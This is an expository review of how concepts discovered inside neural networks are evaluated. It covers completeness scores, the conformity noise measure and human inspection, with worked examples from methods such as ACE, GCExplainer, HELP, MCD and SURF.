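# Judging the Concepts Found Inside Neural Networks: Completeness Scores, Noise Measures and Human Inspection

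## Background: concepts found inside a network and how people see them

Concept discovery is a family of methods for explaining the predictions of a trained neural network. These methods analyze the numbers the network computes between input and output, find patterns that recur across many inputs, and explain predictions in terms of those patterns, which researchers call concepts. For example, one explanation might be that the network classifies a photograph as a police van because of the tyre and the police logo.

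Nobody lists the concepts beforehand, so they have no names, and someone has to look at examples of each one to work out what it is. Researchers have devised scores that rate concepts automatically, but a person may not recognise a concept that scores well.

Many older explanation methods assign a weight to every pixel of a single picture, whereas a concept applies across a whole class of pictures. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) objected that a map of these weights covers only one picture, so a person must go through many pictures to learn anything about the class.

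### Activations

A neural network computes in layers. An image enters as a grid of numbers, the colour values of its pixels. The first layer combines these numbers using weights learned in training, applies a simple function, and passes the resulting list of numbers to the next layer, which does the same. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and the unit that produces each one is a neuron. In a classifier, the last layer gives each class a score. A final step turns the scores into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

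One can cut such a network in two at any layer. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) write the network as f(x) = h(Φ(x)), where Φ is everything up to the cut and h is everything after it. Because h computes its prediction only from the activations at the cut, researchers look for concepts there. Their example is VGG-16, a standard image classifier that takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. At its fifth convolutional layer, the activations form a 7 × 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position. The numbers at each position depend on a square of the picture 164 pixels wide, and these squares overlap heavily.

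A single one of the 512 numbers often has no clear meaning by itself. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and describes another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Concept methods therefore look for patterns across many neurons. With the 512 numbers as coordinates, each patch of a picture is a point in a 512-dimensional space. A concept can then be a cluster of nearby points. It can also be a direction, meaning a weighted mixture of neurons, along which some patches lie far out and others do not.

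### From image patches to exemplars

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a procedure called ACE and ran it on Inception-V3, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes. For a class such as police vans, ACE starts with 50 training images. It divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the coarse segments can contain whole parts of an object and the fine ones a colour or texture. This produces about 7,250 patches. ACE fits each patch to the network's input size, with grey padding, runs it through the network separately, and records the activations of one late layer.

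The k-means algorithm then places 25 centres among the points. It assigns every patch to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats these two steps until the centres stop moving. ACE keeps the 40 patches closest to each centre, which leaves at most 1,000 of the 7,250. It also drops clusters whose patches come from only one or a few photographs, because many pieces of the same lawn form a tight cluster but have little to do with police vans. Each remaining cluster is a concept, and its patches are the exemplars, the inputs or parts of inputs that a person sees as instances of the concept.

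Finally, ACE ranks the concepts by how often shifting an image's activations slightly towards the concept would raise the score for the class. For police vans, the tyre and the police logo were important, but asphalt was not, although it appears in nearly every photograph of a van. Surprisingly, the most important concept for basketball was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. When the researchers inspected 50 training images, they found a jersey in 48.

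Each concept is a centre in a space of very many dimensions, so a person reading the results sees only a few patches and supplies a name such as "tyre". The patches are grouped by the distances between their activations, and she can name a group only if the network's similarities happen to match her own. Ghorbani and colleagues report that some clusters looked incoherent and give a mismatch of this kind as one possible cause, though no such cluster was among the five most important concepts for any of the 100 classes they studied. ACE also made splits that a person would be unlikely to make, such as returning wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts.

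### Graphs, subgraphs and isomorphism

Much data comes in forms other than pictures, such as graphs. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. A molecule fits this form well, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. *Understanding Convolutions on Graphs* (2021) lists social networks, citations and transactions as other examples. A subgraph is a selection of a graph's nodes with edges between them. In the nitro group, NO₂, a nitrogen atom is joined to two oxygen atoms, which makes a subgraph of three nodes and two edges. Chemists call such recurring fragments functional groups, and they can serve as concepts for a molecule, as the tyre does for the van.

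A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers for every node. In each layer, every node v updates its list x from those of its neighbours:

new xᵥ = φ( xᵥ , ⊕ ψ(xᵤ, xᵥ) )

Here ψ computes a message from each neighbour u, ⊕ pools the messages regardless of order (for example, by summing them), and φ combines the result with the node's own numbers. Training sets both φ and ψ. In a nitro group attached to a carbon atom, the nitrogen's list of numbers at first records only that the atom is nitrogen. After one layer it also depends on the two oxygens and the carbon, and after two layers it also depends on the atoms bonded to that carbon. *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) shows that each node accumulates information from the nodes around it through the layers.

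Nodes with similar surroundings therefore tend to have similar activations, and clustering can group them. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) applies k-means to the last such layer of a graph network. Each exemplar is the part of the graph within a user-chosen number of steps from a node, and the method draws the five exemplars nearest to the cluster's centre. The radius affects how easily a viewer can identify the concept. In a test graph with 80 small house shapes attached to a random base, drawings with a radius of two steps showed the whole house. A radius of three steps also included nodes from the base, which made the same concept harder to identify.

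Graphs have an advantage over pictures because we can define exactly when two of them are the same. Two photographs of tyres differ in almost every pixel, so "the same" can only mean "similar enough". Two graphs are isomorphic if their nodes can be paired off so that every edge in one corresponds to an edge in the other, however they are drawn. If the nodes carry labels, the labels must match too. This matters in chemistry, where three carbon atoms in a row have the same shape as the oxygen, nitrogen and oxygen of a nitro group, and only the labels tell them apart. *Everybody Needs a Little HELP* (Jürß, Magister and colleagues, 2023) takes atom types into account for this reason. Its measure of noise, conformity, requires an exact definition of sameness because it counts how many of a concept's exemplars belong to types that occur frequently, and a type is a set of isomorphic subgraphs.

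HELP is a graph network with clustering built in. After a few layers, it clusters the nodes and merges connected nodes of the same cluster into a single node. It then repeats the process on the smaller graph. A functional group can therefore become one node, and later concepts can be made up of earlier ones. The merging also determines which atoms belong to a concept, whereas GCExplainer shows the whole neighbourhood, including any irrelevant atoms.

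### How the methods developed

These methods grew out of one another within a few years. In TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), by Kim and colleagues, people supply the concepts. To test "striped", someone collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and a linear classifier learns to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the boundary represents stripes, and TCAV measures how often a small step in that direction raises the score for "zebra". TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought of. ACE removed that limit in 2019 by clustering image segments, and it used TCAV's measure to rank the resulting concepts. Yeh and colleagues saw that neither method tests whether a set of concepts is enough to account for a prediction, even if each one matters to it. They proposed a completeness score, which measures how well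 the output can be recovered from the concepts alone. GCExplainer applied clustering to graphs in 2021, and HELP added the hierarchy in 2023. Also in 2023, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract thousands of concepts from a small language model.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through an internal code. In a sparse autoencoder the code can be larger than the input, but a penalty keeps most of it at zero for any one input. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion samples of activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied most closely a version with 4,096 code units, which they call features. The autoencoder approximates each activation vector x as a sum:

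x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, and b is a constant. Only a few of the f are above zero at a time. This method is related to ACE, which groups patches with k-means. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats k-means, sparse autoencoders and several methods between them as versions of one problem, reconstructing activations from a limited set of directions. K-means uses only one direction from the set for each patch.

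Training rewards an accurate sum and few active features, regardless of whether people can understand those features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the training objective would be met equally well if no direction made sense to anyone. A person or another model labels each feature afterwards by reading the inputs on which it is most active and noting what they share. Image concepts get their names in the same way. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026), which describes TCAV and the discovery methods in common mathematical terms, leaves users to identify and name discovered concepts from representative images and similar displays.

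A 2026 technique, the natural language autoencoder, tries to avoid the labelling step by using English text as the code. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short description, a second copy turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards a close match with the original. For several of Anthropic's Claude models, the second copy could use the descriptions to recover about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. Šekrst and Geld object that a close match shows only that the text carries enough information to identify the activation. The text could still misdescribe what the activation does.

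### Faithfulness and intelligibility

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, and a description can be easy to read without being faithful. A concept is intelligible if a person can correctly state what it responds to and apply that statement to new cases. A cluster of activations may be a real pattern in the network but not be intelligible, because nobody can tell what it is.

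An explanation can be easy to understand without being faithful to the network, and the reverse is also possible. Asphalt is an easy concept to recognise, but using it to explain the police-van predictions would be unfaithful, since asphalt has little weight in them. If all 25,088 activations of the VGG-16 layer were offered as "concepts", they would determine the output completely, but a person would learn nothing from them.

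*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws an earlier, related distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. It gives the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case of all there. Plausibility is a weaker requirement than intelligibility, though. A viewer might look at a row of exemplars and feel sure that the concept is the police logo, when the cluster in fact gathers any white lettering on dark paint. Her reading is plausible to her, but she would wrongly expect the cluster to exclude a delivery van with the same kind of lettering.

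Neither property is easy to measure. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so tests of faithfulness rely on proxies whose results vary between tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, and *FACE* (2025) calls the faithfulness of concept methods critical and often under-examined. Why people can understand some directions in activation space and not others is also an open question, according to Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar's *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022). *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) gives each property its own automatic measure. It estimates readability from the coherence of the patterns that activate a concept most, but warns that coherence is not a perfect measure of readability. Bricken and colleagues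 spent quite some time looking for one number that would show whether their autoencoder was working, and found nothing satisfactory.

Jürß and colleagues report both completeness and conformity for HELP, and they also inspect the concepts themselves. In a set of molecules labelled mutagenic or non-mutagenic, one concept consisted of NO₂ groups and another of aromatic rings. Chemists already knew that both strongly affect mutagenicity, which made the inspection unusually easy to check. Jürß and colleagues call qualitative analysis "crucial" because human understanding is "a highly subjective matter", so metrics give only limited insight into whether discovered concepts are useful.

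## What a completeness score measures

To compute a completeness score, researchers make the prediction using only the concept values and discard the rest of the activations. If the prediction is still nearly as good, the concepts hold most of the information it depends on. Some researchers compare the recovered prediction with the true label, and others compare it with the model's own output. They also choose a head, the function that turns concept values into a prediction. Both choices can change the score a great deal.

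### The original definition

Yeh and colleagues define a concept as a direction in activation space, written as a vector of length one. VGG-16, cut at its fifth convolutional layer, turns a picture into 512 numbers at each of 49 positions. Suppose a discovery method has found ten concepts in this layer.

At each position, the method scales the vector of 512 activations to length one and takes its inner product with each concept vector. The result is close to 1 if the two vectors point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The method sets values below a threshold β to zero, because a low value means only that the patch is not an instance of the concept, however low it is. Yeh and colleagues set β to 0.2 for synthetic images, 0.3 for film reviews and 0 for animal photographs. They then rescale the ten values at each position to length one. This process replaces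 the picture's 25,088 activations with 490 concept scores.

To turn these scores into a prediction, a small network g, a two-layer perceptron with 500 hidden units, first maps the 490 scores back to 25,088 activations. The model's own upper part, h, then predicts a class from these activations. The head consists of g followed by h, and training adjusts only g. Keeping h unchanged makes the completeness score depend on the model under study, and training g alone takes much less computation than training a whole new classifier.

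The completeness score is then

completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

A_concepts is the best accuracy that any g can achieve from the concept scores, A_model is the accuracy of the original model, and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. All three are measured against the true label. A score of 0 means that the concepts predict the label no better than guessing, and 1 means that they predict it as well as the model does. For example, Yeh and colleagues studied a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9. They found four concepts in it that together had a completeness of 0.97. With chance at 0.5, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.89 from the four concepts alone.

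The definition refers to the best possible g, but in practice researchers train a single g and hope it comes close. If the training goes badly, a good set of concepts will look incomplete.

Yeh and colleagues justify the score with an example. The input is m independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each bit is one concept. The model outputs the XOR of all the bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. With three bits, someone who knows that the first is 1 and the second is 0 still cannot predict the output, because it is 1 if the third bit is 0 and 0 if the third bit is 1. The best accuracy from any m − 1 bits is therefore 0.5, the same as chance, so their completeness is (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0. The full set of m bits has a completeness of 1.

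The completeness score can reveal this kind of gap, which scoring concepts one at a time would miss. TCAV measures whether a small step towards a concept raises the output. It might overlook the XOR concepts altogether, because flipping a bit raises the XOR on half of the inputs and lowers it on the other half.

Concepts in a low-scoring set can still be relevant. In the example, each of the m − 1 bits matters exactly as much as the missing one. Yeh and colleagues divide the credit among concepts using the Shapley value from game theory, and call the result ConceptSHAP. A concept's ConceptSHAP value is the average amount it raises completeness when it is added, taken over every order in which the concepts can be added one by one to an empty set. For the XOR model, only the last bit added raises completeness, and each bit comes last in 1/m of the orders, so each receives 1/m.

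### Completeness for graphs

GCExplainer uses a simpler completeness score. Its clustering puts every node in exactly one cluster, so a node's only concept value is its cluster number. Magister and colleagues train a decision tree, a classifier that works through a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the true label from this number. Completeness is the tree's accuracy on test data. They chose a tree because cluster numbers are arbitrary, and classifiers such as logistic regression may be unable to separate them. With only this number as input, the tree can do little more than give each concept the most common label among its training nodes.

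Unlike the original score, this one does not subtract chance accuracy or divide by the model's accuracy, and it uses no part of the network above the clustered layer. The table shows the scores for seven datasets. The first five are artificial graphs in which the task is to classify each node. BA-Shapes is the test graph with the small houses. The last two datasets involve classifying whole graphs. One contains molecules, which are classified as mutagenic or not, and the other contains Reddit threads, which are classified as question-and-answer or discussion. In the Reddit graphs, nodes are users and an edge means that one replied to the other.

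| Dataset | Completeness (target: true label) | Model accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Grid | 1.000 | 0.952 | +0.048 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.964 | 0.956 | +0.008 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.965 | 0.957 | +0.008 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.949 | 0.955 | −0.006 |
| BA-Community | 0.678 | 0.990 | −0.312 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 0.967 | 0.899 | +0.068 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.713 | 0.869 | −0.156 |

(A second table in *GCExplainer* has the accuracies for BA-Community and BA-Grid the other way round, at 95.2 and 99.0 per cent. The concepts for BA-Grid score higher than the model in either case.)

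The score depends on the number of clusters. On BA-Shapes it was 0.810 with five clusters, 0.964 with ten and 0.956 with fifteen. Magister and colleagues take the low score for Mutagenicity as a sign that 30 clusters were too few, but add that the concepts still describe 71.3 per cent of the dataset. That description seems generous, since random guessing between two classes is right half of the time. On the scale of Yeh and colleagues, with chance at 0.5, the same result would be (0.713 − 0.5) / (0.869 − 0.5), or about 0.58.

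In four of the seven rows, the concepts predict the label better than the model they are supposed to explain. Some of these gaps are tiny: BA-Shapes has about 140 test nodes, so a difference of 0.008 is roughly one node. The gap on REDDIT-BINARY, where the concepts score 0.967 and the model 0.899, is too large to dismiss this way.

The tree's score can exceed the model's accuracy because the target is the true label. If the network misclassifies a thread, a tree trained to match the network's output would have to repeat the mistake, but a tree trained on the labels scores higher by avoiding it. The activations may contain information that the network's last layer uses badly, and the tree is a new classifier that can use it better. The score of Yeh and colleagues can rise above 1 for the same reason. Magister and colleagues read a score above the model's accuracy as evidence that the set of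 concepts is complete. It is certainly evidence that the clusters are informative about the threads. But clusters from the network's first layer already scored 0.924 on the same dataset, which suggests that much of the score reflects how easy the threads are to tell apart rather than how this network does it.

The two Reddit figures also differ in that one is an average over nodes and the other over graphs. Jürß and colleagues point out that GCExplainer predicts the class of a whole graph from one node at a time and averages over the nodes, whereas the model's accuracy is the share of graphs it classifies correctly. If the average pools the nodes of all threads, a thread with 900 users counts nine times as much as one with 100. A tree that predicts the right class from every node of the first thread and the wrong class from every node of the second would score 90 per cent, although it classified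 only one of the two threads correctly.

HELP avoids this problem by predicting the class from the multiset of concepts in the graph (which concepts occur and how often). A molecule might have two aromatic rings and one nitro group, for example. The decision tree takes these counts together as input, so it can use combinations of concepts, and anyone who reads the tree can see how they lead to a prediction. The target is still the true label. Jürß and colleagues compute the score after each of HELP's merging steps, so every level of the hierarchy has its own score.

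Jürß and colleagues also measure how complete the raw input is. For a molecule, they give the decision tree only the node features, which record the type of each atom, with no information about bonds. On BBBP, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain, this baseline scores 79.4 per cent. GCExplainer's concepts score 86.0 per cent on the same measure, so most of that score can be reached from the atom types alone. The concepts add more on Mutagenicity, where they score 77.5 per cent against a baseline of 62.1. On an artificial dataset that Jürß and colleagues built from nested shapes, the concepts score 100 per cent and the baseline 46.9.

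Jürß and colleagues recommend reporting this baseline alongside any completeness score on graphs, and there seems to be little reason not to. HELP's own concepts score only 1.4 points higher than the baseline on BBBP after the first merging step. They argue that HELP produces fewer concepts than there are nodes, so each concept is more informative than a single atom, even at a similar score.

A low completeness score can also mislead. In another artificial dataset, the task is to tell whether a graph consists of one circle or two, and HELP solves it perfectly. The ideal strategy is to put every node into the same concept, merge connected nodes, and let the later layers use the number of pieces that remain. HELP's completeness is nevertheless 52.3 per cent, about the accuracy of always guessing the more common class. The score is low because it is based on concept identities, while all the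 information is in how the nodes are connected.

### Recovering the model's own output

A set of concepts can predict the labels exactly as well as the model does and still explain the model poorly. If both are right about 900 of 1,000 photographs but wrong about different ones, they disagree on 200 photographs, yet the completeness score against labels is 1. The model's own output is the more natural target for an explanation of the model.

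Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, split this output exactly into contributions from concepts. They work at the last hidden layer of an image classifier, where only averaging over positions and a linear classifier remain. MCD clusters the activations and treats each cluster as a subspace, which may span several directions rather than one. Whatever part of the activation space these subspaces leave uncovered becomes one more concept, the orthogonal complement. Every activation vector x is then a unique sum of parts, one from each concept:

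x = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_rest

The classifier computes the score for a class, before conversion to a probability, as x·w + b, where w is a list of weights for that class and b is a constant. Since this is linear, the score splits in the same way:

x·w + b = x₁·w + x₂·w + … + x_rest·w + b

Suppose there are three activations and w = (2, 1, 2). One concept lies along the first axis, another lies along the second, and the third axis is the remainder. Ignoring b, the input x = (1, 2, 0.5) has a score of 5. Each concept contributes 2 and the remainder contributes 1.

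These contributions always add up to the model's output, without any training of a head. But they would do so for any choice of subspaces, including random ones, because the remainder takes up whatever the others miss. The sum by itself is therefore no evidence that the concepts are good. Vielhaben and colleagues have a separate completeness score for this, the share of the squared length of w that lies outside the remainder:

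completeness = 1 − |w_rest|² / |w|²

In the small case, the score is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56. They use enough concepts for each class to bring the score to 0.5. For police vans in one network, this took five concepts, which they tentatively describe as windows and livery, livery, blue lights, building, and tyres.

This score depends only on the weights, not on which activations occur. In the small case, the input (0, 0, 2.5) also gives an output of 5, all of it from the remainder, and completeness is still 0.56. A completeness of 0.5 is also easy to reach if the subspaces are large, since a random subspace with half of the layer's dimensions would reach it on average. Vielhaben and colleagues report that MCD needs fewer concepts than methods based on single directions to reach a given completeness. Fewer concepts do make the explanation shorter, but one MCD concept can span many directions,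 so comparing methods by number of concepts favours MCD.

Kůr and colleagues offer a more general treatment that takes the distribution of inputs into account. They view a discovery method as an encoder, which turns activations into concept values, and a decoder, which turns concept values back into approximate activations. With k-means, for example, the encoder picks the nearest centre and the decoder returns that centre. They then define three errors, each a root mean square over inputs, with 0 as the best value:

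- The reconstruction error is the distance between the original activations and the decoded ones.
- The fidelity error is the distance between the model's output and the output that its own upper part h produces from the decoded activations.
- The model completeness error is the distance between the model's output and the best approximation that any head whatsoever can compute from the concept values.

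The target in the last two is the model's own output, and labels play no part. The three errors form a chain:

model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The first inequality holds because decoding the concepts and then applying h is one possible head, and the best head must do at least as well. In the second, L is the Lipschitz constant of h, so h can amplify an error in the reconstruction by at most a factor of L. For example, if L is 3, two activation vectors at a distance of 1 lead to outputs at most 3 apart.

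Yeh and colleagues had already linked reconstruction to completeness. They proved that principal component analysis, which finds the directions that reconstruct the activations with the least squared error, also maximises a squared-error version of completeness. But they had to assume, among other things, that h preserves distances, and they called their assumptions extremely stringent. In a real network, later layers can drive two almost identical activation vectors far apart. The inequality of Kůr and colleagues does not require h to preserve distances, and L measures how much h can magnify small differences between activations.

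A perfect reconstruction guarantees perfect completeness whatever the concepts look like, so any reversible recoding of the activations also gets a perfect score. Kůr and colleagues state that their guarantees do not show that anyone can understand the concepts.

The usefulness of the chain for imperfect reconstructions depends on how close the inequalities are to equalities. Kůr and colleagues measured this on ResNet-50, an image classifier with a thousand classes. They fitted five discovery methods, with 5, 25 and 50 concepts each, on half of a sample of 25,000 images and tested them on the other half. They repeated this with three random samples.

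The second inequality was loose. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth at an earlier cut, after the last block of convolutions. These ratios were almost the same for every method and every number of concepts. L is determined by the direction to which h is most sensitive, but most of the reconstruction error lies in directions that have little effect on h's output. At the earlier cut, h also averages over 49 positions, and the errors there partly cancel. A small reconstruction error guarantees a small completeness error, but concepts may still be complete when the reconstruction error is large.

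The first inequality appears to be much tighter. Nobody can search through all possible heads, so Kůr and colleagues trained two kinds and kept the better one, which reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9 per cent. For k-means just before the final layer, training brought no improvement, because the decoder and h already map each cluster to roughly its average output, and no head that receives only the cluster can do better. For the other methods, an untried head might do better, so these results don't prove that the gap is small. But they suggest that the fidelity error, which is easy to compute, is a reasonable stand-in for the completeness error in networks like this one. At both cuts, h was linear, and the result may not hold for earlier layers.

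Kůr and colleagues also cover MCD's kind of completeness, in which the concepts' contributions add up to the output. If the decoder and h are both linear (up to a constant), the contributions add up exactly to the output from the decoded activations, so the only remaining error is the fidelity error. MCD is the special case in which that error is also zero. Their bound still holds with a nonlinear decoder, but it was hundreds of times larger than the actual error, so it is of little practical use.

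### How the head changes the result

Kůr and colleagues allow any head because they want to know what information the concepts contain. Kumar and Ahuja argue against this in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026). They call the head a surrogate and treat it as a model of the reasoning a person must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. Suppose a user sees ten concepts and the importance of each, but the score comes from a trained network with a million parameters that she never sees. The explanation looks simple and scores well, but she cannot work out the prediction from it.

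They make two further objections to earlier scores, including that of Yeh and colleagues. First, the user sees the importances, but the head does not use them, so wrong importances cannot lower the score. Second, the scores cover only one class, either the correct one or the one with the highest output, and leave out errors in all the others.

Their alternative, SURF, has a head with no trainable parameters. For each class, it multiplies every concept value by that concept's importance and adds up the results. It then compares these sums with the model's outputs for all classes. Like MCD, it works at the final layer, where the model itself computes a weighted sum.

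To compare the measures, Kumar and Ahuja applied them to three explanations whose quality they knew. The first was a perfect explanation, which reproduces the model's final layer. The second used random numbers as importances, and the third used random concepts as well. A sensible measure should give the first a perfect score and the others progressively worse ones.

The measure of Yeh and colleagues did the reverse. With one training loss, its head picked the model's top class for only 9.0 per cent of inputs when given the perfect explanation, but for 97.6 per cent when given the fully random one. The perfect explanation contains everything needed to compute the output, so the low score must come from the trained head. A large enough head can presumably learn to read the class off almost any sufficiently rich set of directions, which would explain its success with random concepts. Even then,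 its average error in the class score was about 180 times the score. With a different training loss, the head picked the model's top class for about 6 per cent of inputs in all three cases.

They also tested a measure from an earlier method called ICE, which decodes the concepts and applies the model's own upper part, much like the fidelity error of Kůr and colleagues. The perfect explanation correctly scored 100 per cent, but so did the one with random importances, because the measure doesn't use the importances. With SURF's head and random importances, the top class still matched the model's for 97.5 per cent of inputs, but the rank correlation with the model's ordering of the classes fell from 1.00 to 0.13. Most completeness scores record only accuracy on the top class, so they would have shown almost none of this damage.

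These results are a good reason to distrust a high completeness score from a large trained head, at least until the same head has done clearly worse on random concepts. But a linear head is not always the right choice either. In the XOR model with two bits, a linear rule can get at most three of the four inputs right, so even with both concepts in the set, completeness would be (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. This cannot happen at the final layer, where the model has only a linear step left to compute. At an earlier layer, a linear head would lower the concepts' score because the model's remaining computation is complex, while an unrestricted head would raise it by using steps that no reader of the explanation could follow.

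## Why a complete set of concepts can be unintelligible

A completeness score depends only on how much information the concepts carry about the output. Any reversible recoding of the concepts preserves that information, since anyone who knows the code can translate back, but it may make the concepts impossible for a person to understand. If these premises hold, a set of concepts can be perfectly complete even though nobody can tell what any of them means.

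### The recoding argument

Suppose a model labels an animal "zebra" when it is both striped and hoofed. A discovery method finds the concepts "striped" and "hoofed" in the model, each with the value 1 if present and 0 if absent. Together they determine the model's output, so their completeness is perfect. Now suppose we replace "striped" with "striped or hoofed but not both" and keep "hoofed".

| Animal | Striped | Hoofed | Striped or hoofed but not both | Model says "zebra" |
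|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Tiger | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Horse | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Lion | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The new pair of concepts contains the same information as the old one, so completeness stays perfect. An animal is striped if exactly one of the two concepts is present, so anyone can work out the old value from the new pair. The rule for "zebra" is also as short as before, because an animal is a zebra if it is hoofed and the new concept is absent.

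The exemplars of the new concept, however, are tigers and horses. A viewer who sees them might conclude that the concept is "large four-legged animals" and so expect it to be present in zebras and lions, but it is absent in both.

The same holds for every reversible recoding, provided that the score allows any head, as the model completeness error of Kůr and colleagues does. Write C(x) for the concept values of an input x, T for the recoding, and T⁻¹ for its reverse. The proof takes two lines:

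- Any head η on the old values has an equal on the new ones, because η(C(x)) = η(T⁻¹(T(C(x)))).
- Any head η′ on the new values has an equal on the old ones, namely the head that first applies T and then η′.

The best head on one set therefore does exactly as well as the best head on the other. The proof holds whether the target is the true label or the model's own output, and for any measure of error.

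It also applies to the original score as Yeh and colleagues define it, because the best possible map g from concept values back to activations can first undo the recoding. The small network they train as g would have to learn T⁻¹ from data, so a complicated recoding could lower the measured score even though it loses no information.

Two yes-or-no concepts have 24 reversible recodings, one for each way of matching the four animals with the four pairs of values. Eight of these only swap the two concepts or reverse them, for example by replacing "striped" with "not striped". A person would hardly mind these changes. In the other 16, one of the concepts is "striped or hoofed but not both" or its opposite. Three concepts have 40,320 reversible recodings, of which 48 only swap or reverse the concepts.

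Some of the rest may still be intelligible. A person who knew the formula for the new zebra concept could apply it easily. But discovery methods give her examples rather than formulas, and few people would infer "striped or hoofed but not both" from pictures of tigers and horses. If the formula combined ten properties in this way, even knowing it would not help much.

The argument has less force against methods such as k-means, which put each input in exactly one cluster. Recoding the cluster numbers only renumbers the clusters, and every cluster keeps its exemplars. But complete clusters can still be incoherent, because completeness requires only information about the output. If one cluster contained all the zebras and another contained the tigers, horses and lions, the cluster number would determine the output perfectly, but the animals in the second cluster would have little in common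 except not being zebras.

### Rotating a real network

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes an experiment that bears on the second and third premises. It used a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that was trained to recognise scenes. For each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, the researchers compared the image regions where the unit was active with regions that people had labelled as objects, parts, textures and so on. They then counted how many different labelled concepts had a matching unit.

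Next, they rotated the activation space at random, so that each new unit was a weighted mixture of all the old ones. A rotation is reversible, so the layer still contained the same information, but the number of concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent.

They retrained the layers above the rotated activations to check that the network could still use them. Accuracy was 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it. They concluded that interpretability "must be measured separately from discrimination ability".

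The count is only a proxy for what people understand, because a unit might respond to something recognisable that is missing from the list of labels. Raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels for this layer, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. Still, the list was the same before and after the rotation, so its gaps seem unlikely to explain such a large drop.

The drop does not occur everywhere. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports the same kind of test on layers with no activation function, the simple function that a network usually applies to each neuron separately. In those layers, rotation did not reduce the number of interpretable units, and in one network, ConvNeXt, the number rose. Presumably the activation function gives single neurons a special role during training, and without it no set of directions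 is special. Recoding the same information can therefore make concepts harder to understand, make them easier to understand, or have no effect.

### Exact reconstruction and principal components

Exact reconstruction of the activations guarantees perfect completeness whatever the concepts mean, but it is usually impossible with fewer concepts than neurons. The natural choice is then principal component analysis. The proof by Yeh and colleagues that the first m principal components maximise a squared-error version of completeness needs strict assumptions:

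- The upper part of the model, h, preserves distances, so two activation vectors are exactly as far apart as their outputs.
- The model's output is exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, on every example.
- The input is not divided into parts, and the concept values are plain inner products with no threshold.
- The map from concept values back to activations is linear.

The proof starts from the fact that principal components, by definition, give the smallest total squared distance between the activations and their reconstructions of any m directions. Because h preserves distances, they also give the smallest total squared distance between the model's real outputs and the outputs computed from the reconstructions. The real outputs equal the labels by assumption, so the outputs computed from the reconstructions are also as close as possible to the labels, regardless of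 what the components mean.

The zebra model illustrates what the components look like and why the assumptions matter. Suppose one neuron records "striped", another records "hoofed", and the data are 10 zebras, 40 tigers, 40 horses and 10 lions. The first principal component is then striped minus hoofed, with tigers at one end, horses at the other, and zebras and lions together in the middle. The second is striped plus hoofed, with zebras at the top, lions at the bottom, and tigers and horses together in between.

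The first component has four times the variance of the second, but it is useless for predicting "zebra" because it has the same value for zebras and lions. The proposition fails here because the model does not preserve distances. Tigers and horses are far apart in activation space, yet the model's output is the same for both. With both components, completeness is perfect again, since one can recover "striped" and "hoofed" from their sum and difference. But the explanation now includes a contrast between tigers and horses that plays no part in the prediction.

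Yeh and colleagues call the lack of human interpretability "a major bottleneck" for principal components. They tested several methods with people, using artificial images with up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. Each method returned five concepts. Participants saw ten examples of each concept and chose the shape that the examples shared. Twenty graduate students took part, and eight of them saw each method.

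Participants found an average of 3.9 of the five relevant shapes with principal components, 3.8 with k-means, 3.0 with ACE and all 5.0 with the researchers' own method. One principal component had two different shapes in all ten of its exemplars, a mixture one would expect from directions chosen for variance alone.

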